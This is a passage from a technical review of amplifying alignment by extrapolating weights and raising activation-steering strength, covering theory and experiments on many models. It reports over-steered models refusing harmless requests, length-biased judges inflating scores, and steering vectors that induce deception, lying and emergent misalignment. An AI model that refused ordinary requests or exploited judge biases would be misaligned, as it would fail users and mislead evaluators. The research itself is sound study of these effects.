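| 1 | 15.2% | 22.4% | 56.8% | 5.6% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 0.4% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 16.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
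| 5 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The total for joy rises along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve and never falls. "Happy" peaks near s = 1.7, then declines as "ecstatic" replaces it. By s = 5, a measure of joy would give a nearly perfect score to a model that can output only one word.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As steering strength increases, the tokens with the highest m always gain probability, those with the lowest always lose it, and every other token's probability has a single peak. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it, which leaves a useful range where the target tokens are still gaining but no single token dominates. The peaks depend on the context, so the best strength does too. Concepts that contain none of the extreme tokens eventually fall to zero probability. The paper's text describes them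 as returning to their unsteered level, which contradicts its theorem.

To measure overall damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token. Near s = 0 it rises by

½·V·s²

where V is the variance of m among the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance, but this depends on the assumption of perfect training. In general, the slope at s = 0 is the average of m under the model's predictions minus its average in the data. If a model gives too little probability to joyful words, a small push towards joy would lower its cross-entropy at first.

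### Why a very strong push hides the prompt

A real transformer has many layers after the steering point, and it normalizes its activations. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard length, which preserves its direction but discards most of the information about its size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to prove what happens at extreme steering strengths.

The residual stream carries s·v from the steered layer to the end of the network. Each later layer normalizes its input, so what it adds to the stream stays within fixed limits. As s grows, s·v therefore becomes far larger than everything else in the stream. If the rest has length 100 and s·v has length 10,000, the sum points within 0.6 degrees of v. The final normalization removes the sum's length, so the logits depend almost entirely on v.

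By this point, every prompt leads to almost the same next-token probabilities. If steering continues as the model writes, the model draws each new token from nearly the same distribution. Cross-entropy therefore levels off at a high value instead of rising forever.

The same geometry explains why equal increases in s turn the activation less and less. If v is at right angles to the activation, adding s·v turns the activation by arctan(η), where η is the relative strength defined earlier. This is 11 degrees at η = 0.2, 45 degrees at η = 1 and 79 degrees at η = 5. The turn always stays below 90 degrees, so raising η beyond 5 can add only about 11 degrees more.

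In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that direction carries most of the information about a concept. They trained simple classifiers on activations from seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only the length did little better than chance. But length still affected fluency. When they turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting the length grow by 20% gave lower perplexity than keeping it fixed, and modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. Direction alone therefore doesn't explain all the damage from strong steering. Xu and colleagues instead assume that ability decays as steering pushes activations away from the region they normally occupy.

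### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered the models towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine.

The predictions about cross-entropy matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength in every model and leveled off at large strengths. The quadratic formula worked only near zero, as the theory predicts.

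The predictions for individual tokens also held fairly well. The researchers picked the eight most likely tokens at a strength of 200 and traced their probabilities back to a strength of zero. Most peaked and then declined as the strength increased, while a few kept rising until they dominated. Tokens such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" were among the most likely for joy, and "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for medicine. However, the theory did not reliably predict which tokens would dominate. Those with the highest m did so when steering was applied at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. This limitation is expected, because the simplified model has no layers after the steered one. Steering at early layers also tended to promote tokens unrelated to the concept.

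The sigmoid prediction held in most cases. For each steering strength, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, results in Llama 2 were less consistent, and steering at early layers was erratic. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most likely token, which produced degenerate text and interrupted the curve's rise.

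The judge caused another mismatch. When the researchers steered a small Gemma model towards evil, the measured level of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early spike. Even a perfect sigmoid would be weak evidence of quality here, because under the standard instructions the judge was to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense.

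### Fully aligned but no longer reading the question

For small steps, both accounts predict a gain that is roughly linear in s and a harm that is roughly quadratic. If we measure gain and harm on a common scale, as b·s and k·s², the best strength is b/(2k). At twice that strength, the harm cancels the whole gain.

At large strengths, Wolf and colleagues predict perfect alignment, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict output that ignores the prompt. Both predictions can be true of the same model. If the fixed distribution favors words of refusal, the model will get a perfect score on harmful instructions, but it will also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. The score of +1 or −1 doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the question. Such a model might also choose the same letter for every multiple-choice question, which would earn about 25% with four options. Wolf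 and colleagues derive the same limit, and their models approached it.

Perfect alignment is not guaranteed in a real transformer, though. The bound reaches 1 only if the logit advantage of aligned answers keeps growing with s, but normalization limits how large any logit can get. Wolf and colleagues observed proportional growth in the hidden state only at small strengths. The fixed distribution might also favor punctuation, which is neither aligned nor misaligned. Their paper extends the theorem to neutral answers, but only under the added assumption that steering also favors aligned answers over neutral ones.

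To choose the strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest value at which the output is not yet clearly degenerate, then searching below it for the value that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a chosen limit.

### The first-order argument for weights

Preference training moves a model in many small steps and recomputes the direction at each one. Weight extrapolation takes the sum of those steps, Δθ = θ_aligned − θ_base, and adds more of it to the weights. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the published revision of their earlier paper, justifies this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there.

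Write A(λ) for the alignment quality of the model with weights θ_base + λΔθ. Near the base model,

A(λ) ≈ A(0) + λ·b

where b is the slope at λ = 0. Setting λ = 1 gives b ≈ A(1) − A(0), which is positive if training improved the model. Substituting this back gives

A(λ) ≈ A(0) + λ·(A(1) − A(0))

The formula predicts that quality keeps rising past λ = 1 and never stops, so it can't be used to find the best λ. Zheng and colleagues apply it only while the total change in weights stays small, and they attribute the sharp drops they saw at large λ to the approximation no longer holding.

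They give two reasons to trust it for moderate steps. First, in the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, preference training moved the weights only about 1/28 as far as the earlier training on demonstrations had. Second, the blends described above improved as λ rose from 0 to 1.

Neither reason establishes what happens beyond λ = 1. Even a small change in weights can have a strongly curved effect on quality, and quality can rise until λ = 1 and fall immediately after.

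### Adding the curvature

The next term in the Taylor expansion is quadratic:

A(λ) ≈ A(0) + b·λ − k·λ²

If k is positive, the curve bends downwards and peaks at λ = b/(2k). For example, if A(0) = 0, b = 1 and k = 0.3, then A(λ) = λ − 0.3λ². The straight-line prediction below uses only the scores at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

| λ | Straight-line prediction | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
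| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 2.33 | 1.63 | 0.70 |
| 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.00 |

Extrapolation raises quality from 0.70 to 0.83 at λ = 1.67. By λ = 2.33 quality is back to 0.70, and by λ = 3.33 the model is no better than the base model. If k were 0.5, quality would still rise from λ = 0 to λ = 1, but it would peak at λ = 1 and any extrapolation would lower it. The test with blended models would look successful in both cases.

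Blends can still be informative if we measure how far their scores lie above the straight line. At λ = 0.5 the example scores 0.425, which is 0.075 above the halfway value of 0.35. For a quadratic curve this excess is k/4, so k = 0.3, b = 0.70 + 0.3 = 1 and the peak is at 1.67. Three measurements, at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, would then locate the optimum without testing any λ above 1. In practice the excess may be small compared with the noise in the scores, and a real curve need not stay quadratic beyond λ = 1.

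The optimal λ also depends on how far training went. If training had stopped halfway along the same line, Δθ would be half as long, b would be half as large and k a quarter as large. The peak would move from λ = 1.67 to λ = 3.33 but stay at the same point in weight space. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models with less preference training did best with more extrapolation.

### What the argument assumes about the path

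The first-order argument uses the slope at the base model, but extrapolation starts from the aligned model. Extrapolation helps only if quality is still rising at the aligned model in the direction away from the base model.

The KL penalty gives one reason to expect this, at least for the reward used in training. At the exact optimum of reward minus β times the KL divergence, the slope of the reward along the line equals β times the slope of the divergence. The divergence normally increases as a model moves away from the base model, so the reward should still be rising at λ = 1. A model that finished training can therefore gain reward from a little extrapolation. The argument covers only the training reward, and the quality people actually want may already be falling.

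The argument also relies on the straight line representing what training did. Training follows a curved path, and Δθ depends only on its start and end. The line may be a reasonable summary when the aligned model was trained from the base model in a short preference stage. It is less reliable for two models trained separately. Zheng and colleagues suggest that quality may then peak somewhere between the two models, which could explain why extrapolating from such pairs did not help. For example, with A(λ) = 1.5λ − λ², the first model (λ = 0) scores 0 and the second (λ = 1) scores 0.50, but the peak is at λ = 0.75, so moving past the second model lowers the score even though it is better than the first.

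## Experiments that extrapolate weights

The first-order argument predicts a gain past λ = 1 but not where the gain ends, so finding the optimum takes experiments. In preference-trained models, the best λ has ranged from 1.1 to 16, and it is usually smaller when the model has had more training. The score can fall much faster after the optimum than it rose before it. Part of the measured gain comes from longer answers.

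### One training run, stopped at four points

Zheng and colleagues ran their most controlled tests on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons that GPT-4 labeled. The full run took 478 steps, and they also trained models for 10%, 20% and 40% of those steps, each starting from the same base model.

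To choose λ, they generated answers to 1,000 held-out instructions at each candidate value and kept the value with the highest average score from an open reward model. They then tested the chosen models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's. Because this judge tends to favor long answers, the benchmark reports a length-controlled win rate alongside the raw one. The base model scored 4.7% raw and 8.7% length-controlled.

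| Share of the full run | Best λ | Raw win rate at λ = 1 | Raw win rate at best λ | Length-controlled at λ = 1 | Length-controlled at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model with a fifth of the training beat the ordinary fully trained model by 4 points on the length-controlled measure. Training it and searching for λ took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 12 for the full training run. Extrapolation also improved the fully trained model, to 20.2%. The two extrapolated models differ by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, because a win rate near 20% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

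Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer training teaches a model more incidental features of the data, and that extrapolation then amplifies them. The reward scores after extrapolation fit this idea, falling from 6.95 for the 20% run to 6.75 for the 40% run and 6.52 for the full run. The length-controlled win rates fit it less well, since the 40% run scored lower than the full run.

The best λ falls from 9.0 to 1.3 as training gets longer, but the best models may be closer together in weight space than this range implies. If the weights moved equally far at every step, the four optima would lie at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 times the distance the weights travel in the full run. These distances vary roughly twofold, compared with sevenfold for λ. This is only a rough check because the weights don't move at a constant speed in real training, but it is consistent with the earlier prediction that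 stopping early changes the best λ more than the best point in weight space.

### A slow rise and a sudden drop

In the 40% run, the reward was higher at λ = 1.5 than at 1.4, but at 1.6 it was lower than with no extrapolation (λ = 1). The quadratic curve described earlier is symmetric about its peak, so if it peaked near 1.5, it would not return to its λ = 1 value until about λ = 2. In the 20% run, the reward peaked at 3.5 and had fallen below its λ = 1 value by λ = 5, again sooner than a symmetric curve would.

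Past the optimal λ, Zheng and colleagues saw gibberish, answers that never ended, and an abnormal jump in average length. These failures may explain why reward drops so steeply. An answer that never stops loses far more reward than one that is slightly worse, and many prompts may start producing endless answers at similar values of λ.

The shape matters when estimating the optimum from blends between λ = 0 and λ = 1. In the 40% run, an estimate only 0.1 too high would have lost more than the whole gain. The 10% run left more room for error, at least in units of λ, since its reward was well above the starting level at both λ = 6 and λ = 11.

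### Longer answers

On the 1,000 held-out instructions, extrapolating the 20% model raised its average answer length from 294 to 567 tokens. In the training data, preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Extrapolation amplified this modest difference, making answers much longer than the typical preferred response.

To test the effect of length bias directly, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs by how much longer the preferred response was and trained first on the pairs with the largest difference. They also varied the number of epochs (passes over the training data), the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). The table compares versions of the 20% run on the same held-out instructions.

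| Version of the 20% run | Reward at λ = 1 | Length at λ = 1 | Best λ | Reward at best λ | Length at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (AdamW optimizer) | 4.37 | 294 | 3.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Largest length differences first | 5.05 | 748 | 1.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| Two epochs | 4.93 | 338 | 1.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three epochs | 4.47 | 323 | none | – | – |
| Learning rate × 2 | 5.20 | 374 | 1.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
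| Learning rate × 4 | 5.33 | 365 | 1.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 246 | 16.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 344 | 1.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

The length-biased model started with a higher reward than the default model, but extrapolation raised its reward by only 0.06, compared with 1.71 for the default. Extrapolation also made its already long answers 127 tokens longer. The length-biased model trained for 40% of the steps did not improve even at λ = 1.1. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bias had degraded the direction of the weight change. The biased models may also have moved further from the base model, which alone would lower the best λ.

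Zheng and colleagues give a similar explanation for the extra epochs and higher learning rates, which also produced longer answers at λ = 1. The evidence for this is weak, because the three-epoch model's answers were only 29 tokens longer than the default model's, yet no extrapolation helped it. Overfitting or a larger weight change seems a more likely cause in that case, and they also mention the larger weight change.

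Among the six versions that improved without deliberate length bias, the extrapolated models rank in the same order by reward as by answer length. AdaGrad has the highest reward and the longest answers, and the two-epoch model has the lowest reward and the shortest answers. The reward model may score longer answers higher, or better answers may need more words. Length alone does not guarantee a high reward, though, since the biased model wrote the longest answers of all and scored only 5.11.

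The table also suggests that the best model to extrapolate is often not the one that performs best without extrapolation. The AdaGrad model had the lowest reward at λ = 1 and the highest after extrapolation.

### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated twelve fully trained models from other developers. They tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1 and again used the reward model to choose among the values. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The table gives the change in each score from λ = 1, with win rates in percentage points.

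| Model | Chosen λ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 1.3 | +3.8 | +3.6 | +0.02 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 1.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.04 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 1.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +0.03 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 1.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 | +0.26 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 1.5 | +7.6 | +4.5 | +0.24 |
| Snorkel 7B | 1.3 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 1.3 | +3.5 | +1.8 | +0.37 |
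| Starling 7B alpha | 1.2 | +3.2 | +1.2 | +0.09 |
| Starling 7B beta | 1.5 | +3.0 | +0.7 | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.5 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1.5 | +7.6 | +4.4 | +0.08 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.5 | +10.1 | +2.4 | +0.13 |

All twelve models improved on all three measures, so the effect is not limited to Zephyr. The length-controlled gain is smaller than the raw gain for every model, averaging 2.1 points compared with 4.4, which suggests that about half of the raw gain came from the judge's bias toward long answers. Eight of the twelve MT-Bench gains are very small, below 0.1.

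InternLM2 20B has the largest gap. Its raw win rate rose from 36.1% to 46.2%, but its length-controlled rate rose only from 24.9% to 27.2%. The raw rate was 11 points above the length-controlled one before extrapolation, a sign of long answers, and 19 points above it afterwards. Extrapolation probably amplified the model's existing tendency to write long answers. The length adjustment is an estimate, though, and may undervalue answers that are longer because they are more complete.

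Other abilities can get worse at the same time. Zheng and colleagues found on six further benchmarks that extrapolation usually amplified the score changes from preference training. In the partly trained Zephyr models, training raised scores on TruthfulQA and lowered them on the GSM8K maths problems, and extrapolation made both changes larger. The side effects were usually smaller in the twelve released models. Zhu, Zhang and Wang saw the same pattern of amplification when they mixed logits.

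### What a reward model can tell us about λ

The AlpacaEval and MT-Bench gains don't come only from picking the luckiest of five models, because the model was chosen by its reward-model scores on different instructions, and a different judge scored the benchmarks. A reward model is also good at detecting collapse, because it gives gibberish a low score. The method can therefore show that some point beyond λ = 1 is better than λ = 1, at least according to these judges.

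Choosing λ by reward cannot show that the chosen value is best for anything other than the reward. Zheng and colleagues report benchmark scores only at λ = 1 and at the chosen value, with nothing in between. For example, a model's length-controlled win rate might peak at λ = 1.2 and lose half its gain over λ = 1 by λ = 1.5. If the reward were still rising at 1.5, the search would choose 1.5, and the reported scores would still show an improvement over λ = 1.

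For seven of the twelve models, the search selected λ = 1.5, the largest value in its range, so their reward may have kept rising beyond it. The limit of 1.5 was based on the 40% Zephyr run, where 1.6 was too large, but the right limit varies between models.

To test whether extrapolation works after other kinds of preference training, Zheng and colleagues applied it to 14 models that Meng and colleagues had trained with seven algorithms, starting from either a Mistral or a Llama 3 base. The reward rose for 13 of them, by between 0.02 and 0.71. The exception was the Mistral model trained with KTO, which did not improve even at λ = 1.1. Zheng and colleagues measured these gains on the same data and with the same kind of score that they had used to choose λ, so the smallest gains could be chance.

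The judges are also not fully independent of the training, because GPT-4 labeled the original preference data and versions of GPT-4 graded both benchmarks. Any bias in GPT-4's ratings could enter the model during training, grow under extrapolation and then raise the model's scores. Blind human comparisons of outputs at several values of λ would be better evidence of what users want.

### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

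Extrapolation usually failed when Zheng and colleagues started from a pretrained model and moved past the version fine-tuned on demonstrations. Some of the models had trouble producing the token that ends an answer, or produced other special tokens by mistake. Training on demonstrations normally uses a higher learning rate and more steps than preference training, and it teaches the model the chat format. Zheng and colleagues think it adds new knowledge, so the weights change too much for a linear approximation.

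The weight difference between a pretrained model and its final chat version includes both stages of training, so a λ that works well for the preference stage alone is a poor guide to how far to extrapolate the combined difference. The separately trained pairs described earlier did not benefit from extrapolation either.

Extrapolation can fail even with a proper preference-trained pair. Storm-7B, which had gone through three rounds of DPO, collapsed at λ = 1.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the reward model used in those rounds. Repeated DPO alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the Snorkel and Llama 3 models in the table had also gone through it and both improved at λ = 1.3. Zheng and colleagues attribute both types of failure to an overly large weight change but report no measurement of it for Storm-7B.

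### How task arithmetic set its coefficient

Experiments with task arithmetic, the older method, mostly avoided overshoot because Ilharco and colleagues never tried a coefficient above 1. When they added vectors for several image tasks, they scaled the sum by a single coefficient, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases. Performance usually peaked well before full strength. The best value varied a lot between combinations, so they recommend tuning it each time.

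A low optimal coefficient makes sense when task vectors are added together. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so the sum of eight vectors of equal length is about 2.8 times as long as any one of them. At a coefficient of 0.4, the scaled sum is only slightly longer than a single task vector at full strength. The best model built from all eight vectors kept 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialized models. These experiments combined skills, so they do not show whether a single skill would improve past λ = 1.

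Subtracting a task vector is closer to amplification, because it moves the weights past the pretrained model, away from the fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues chose the largest subtraction coefficient that limited harm to the model's other abilities. An image model had to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, and a language model's perplexity had to stay within 0.5 points of its original value.

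With the largest image model, average accuracy on the tasks it was meant to forget fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. As the coefficient grew, accuracy on the unwanted task at first fell faster than general accuracy, which left a useful range of coefficients. With a random vector of the same size, both accuracies declined together, so there was no such range.

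The side effects are small partly because of this rule. In the GPT-2 Large experiment described earlier, perplexity rose by exactly the 0.5 points allowed, so the main result is how much toxicity the method removed within that limit. A limit is necessary because ranking methods by toxicity alone would have put a ruined model first. In the same experiment, a comparison method that trained the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments cut its toxic outputs to 0% but raised its perplexity above ten billion.

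### Later sweeps and reasoning models

Later work on preference-trained models also found a moderate optimum. *PEO* (2025) extrapolates models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, and searched extrapolation weights from 0.1 to 2.0. The best pair was 0.75 and 0.50 for both Llama models it lists. The search included larger weights that did no better, which was not the case in most of the twelve-model search. *EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined weight extrapolation with contrastive decoding.

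Reasoning models often learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both the weights and the log-probabilities of tokens change roughly linearly during RLVR. For most of them, a straight line explained more than 70% of the variation across training steps. This makes extrapolation look promising, but the linear trend may not continue beyond the steps used to fit it.

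*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) tested such a prediction on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. It fitted a line to the weights from the first 75 training steps, extended it to step 500 and compared the predicted weights with the real ones. The cosine similarity between the predicted and real weight changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.72 to 0.35 as the prediction reached further ahead. At step 500 the two changes were about 70 degrees apart, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as long as the real one.

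The predicted change still covered most of the real movement (2.7 × 0.35 ≈ 0.95), but it also contained a sideways part about 2.5 times as long as the real change. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many weight matrices. Some sideways movement may not affect the model's answers, so the drift alone does not prove a loss of accuracy.

In the image models of Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, task vectors came close to their final direction early in fine-tuning, and vectors taken after a few hundred steps worked almost as well as the final ones. Whether an early direction is worth extending therefore depends on the kind of training.

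Extrapolation can also change how a model fails while barely changing how often it succeeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated along the line through two checkpoints of a coding model, both trained with reinforcement learning. The checkpoint at λ = 0 more often wrote programs that exceeded the time or memory limits, and the one at λ = 1 more often wrote programs that gave wrong answers. As λ increased from −0.5 to 1.5, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat, while failures from resource limits kept falling and wrong answers kept rising. Formatting errors became common only at extreme values in either direction, and eventually the model's output collapsed.

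## Experiments that raise activation steering strength

Theory predicts that steering gains grow roughly in proportion to strength at first, that harm grows faster, and that the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. Experiments that fix a vector and vary its strength broadly agree, and show three kinds of failure. The model can express too much of the trait, for instance by refusing harmless requests. It can lose unrelated abilities, such as maths, while its writing stays clear. It can also produce text that makes no sense. A judge that scores only the trait will miss the lost abilities and can miss the nonsensical text.

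Nearly all of these experiments steer along directions found inside a single model, so they bear on aligned-minus-base amplification by analogy.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early broad sweep of steering strengths. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. These directions are called features, and each is labeled based on the texts that activate it. The researchers chose 29 features out of millions, mostly related to social bias and politics. They steered Claude 3 Sonnet by adding a feature's direction to its residual stream, and varied the steering factor from −20 to 20.

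Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, held up fairly well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features and mostly the same on PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how the model's text changed as a feature for awareness of gender bias was amplified. The prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered several endings, some using "he" and others "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it talked about men going into elementary teaching and never completed the sentence. A judge asked only whether the reply discussed gender would have had no reason to mark down the reply at 12.

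Steering changed untargeted traits even at strengths between −5 and 5. Raising the gender-bias feature across this range increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. MMLU does not measure these changes, so a stable MMLU score does not show that steering changed only its target.

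One likely cause is that feature directions overlap. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, point out that a push of size s along one direction also moves the activation by about s·c along any other direction whose cosine similarity with it is c. The unwanted movement therefore grows in proportion to s. If c is 0.3, a push of 10 also moves the activation by about 3 along the second direction.

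Associations the model learned in training may also contribute to these side effects, because prompts had similar ones. When Durmus told the model to hold a particular view on abortion, its answers on immigration changed as well. It chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion and 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights. But the share did not fall steadily as support increased, since it was 41% when the model was told that it strongly supported abortion rights.

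Raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives had the beneficial side effect of reducing bias scores in all nine categories of a social bias test, without lowering accuracy on the test. Raising a neutrality feature also reduced all nine scores but lowered accuracy somewhat. Both results come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, a method Anthropic describes as noisy.

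### Fifty behaviors with different curves

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) built steering vectors for character traits from contrasting prompts. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used the same method for 50 behaviors in five categories. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

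In Bas and Novak's experiments, the average trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell sharply throughout, approaching zero at large coefficients. The decline in the trait score differs from the S-shaped curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, which level off at a high value. A plausible reason is that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge accepted any word linked to the concept, while Bas and Novak's used a detailed rubric for each trait, which incoherent text would rarely satisfy.

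Not every behavior followed the average. A minority, mainly matters of formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie did worst and lost quality early. Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply asking the same model to play the role. These are the mean trait scores:

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
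| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. This would explain the low score for public figures. However, they tested only one layer, and other behaviors might respond better at a different layer.

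The description of the sweep and the table rank the categories differently. In the description, stock characters and style cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors peak lower and decline sooner. In the table, personality traits score highest and stock characters score well below them. The two sets of results may come from different coefficients. Both support the claim that behaviors respond differently to steering, but the exact ranking is uncertain.

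The trait scores also don't measure relevance or coherence. Across all behaviors, steering had a mean relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Its mean coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Even for personality traits, where steering scored slightly higher than prompting, a user might well prefer the prompted answers.

Bas and Novak looked for a way to predict which behaviors would steer well. The distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (r = −0.05). The number of examples mattered more. In their example, a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. A small sample leaves more random error in the vector, and a larger coefficient amplifies that error along with the useful signal, so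 the best coefficient depends partly on how accurately the vector was estimated.

### When the trait score only rises

Some studies report that the trait never falls as strength increases, but their methods make a fall hard to detect. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) showed a model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that suited its persona. With one type of vector, the choices moved steadily from one extreme to the other as strength changed. A second type moved them less reliably, and two others had no reliable effect. Picking from a list is much easier than writing an answer, so the choices could shift steadily even at strengths where the model would write poor prose.

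*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also found a monotone relationship, this time in text scored by a judge model, after removing every setting that worsened perplexity by more than 50%. This filter is a sensible way to define a usable range, and personality can be adjusted smoothly within it. However, the curve can't show what the trait does at the higher strengths that the filter removed.

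### How quickly the text breaks down

Coherence can disappear over a narrow range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* added vectors to layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B and used a judge model to score the coherence of 313 responses at each strength. A response passed if it scored above 50 out of 100.

| Steering strength | Responses that passed | Mean coherence |
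|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

These figures show that tripling a harmless-looking strength can ruin most of the output. They don't measure how far steering can improve alignment, because the vector pointed towards misaligned behavior.

Sweeps of steering strength are easier to compare when strength is measured relative to the activation norm. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) ran such a sweep in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, for an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. A literary artist on the team rated each of the book's 529 paragraphs from calm to hurricane. The steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on calm paragraphs and on stormy ones. The team tested eight relative strengths η from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of the model's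 28 layers, in both directions.

The researchers measured the storm level with a probe, a simple linear model that estimates it from the activations. A judge model separately rated coherence from 1 to 5. Steering changed the probe score most in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, and coherence fell at those same settings. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91 for coherence. The eight settings kept for the installation averaged 3.5, even though the researchers had chosen them partly for coherence.

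Steering made calm passages stormy more easily than the reverse. Steering towards calm also visibly increased the number of passages about wives, daughters and governesses. The unsteered model already tended to mention women in calm scenes, and steering amplified this association.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to improve the text with steering. They built vectors pointing from degenerate passages, such as repetition loops and sudden refusals, towards Conrad's prose, and added these vectors while the model continued an already degenerate passage. The judge rated 83% of the continuations clean without steering, 78% at η = 0.05 and 10% at η = 0.5. In contrast, scores from a probe trained to detect degenerate text indicated that strong steering in the middle layers had worked.

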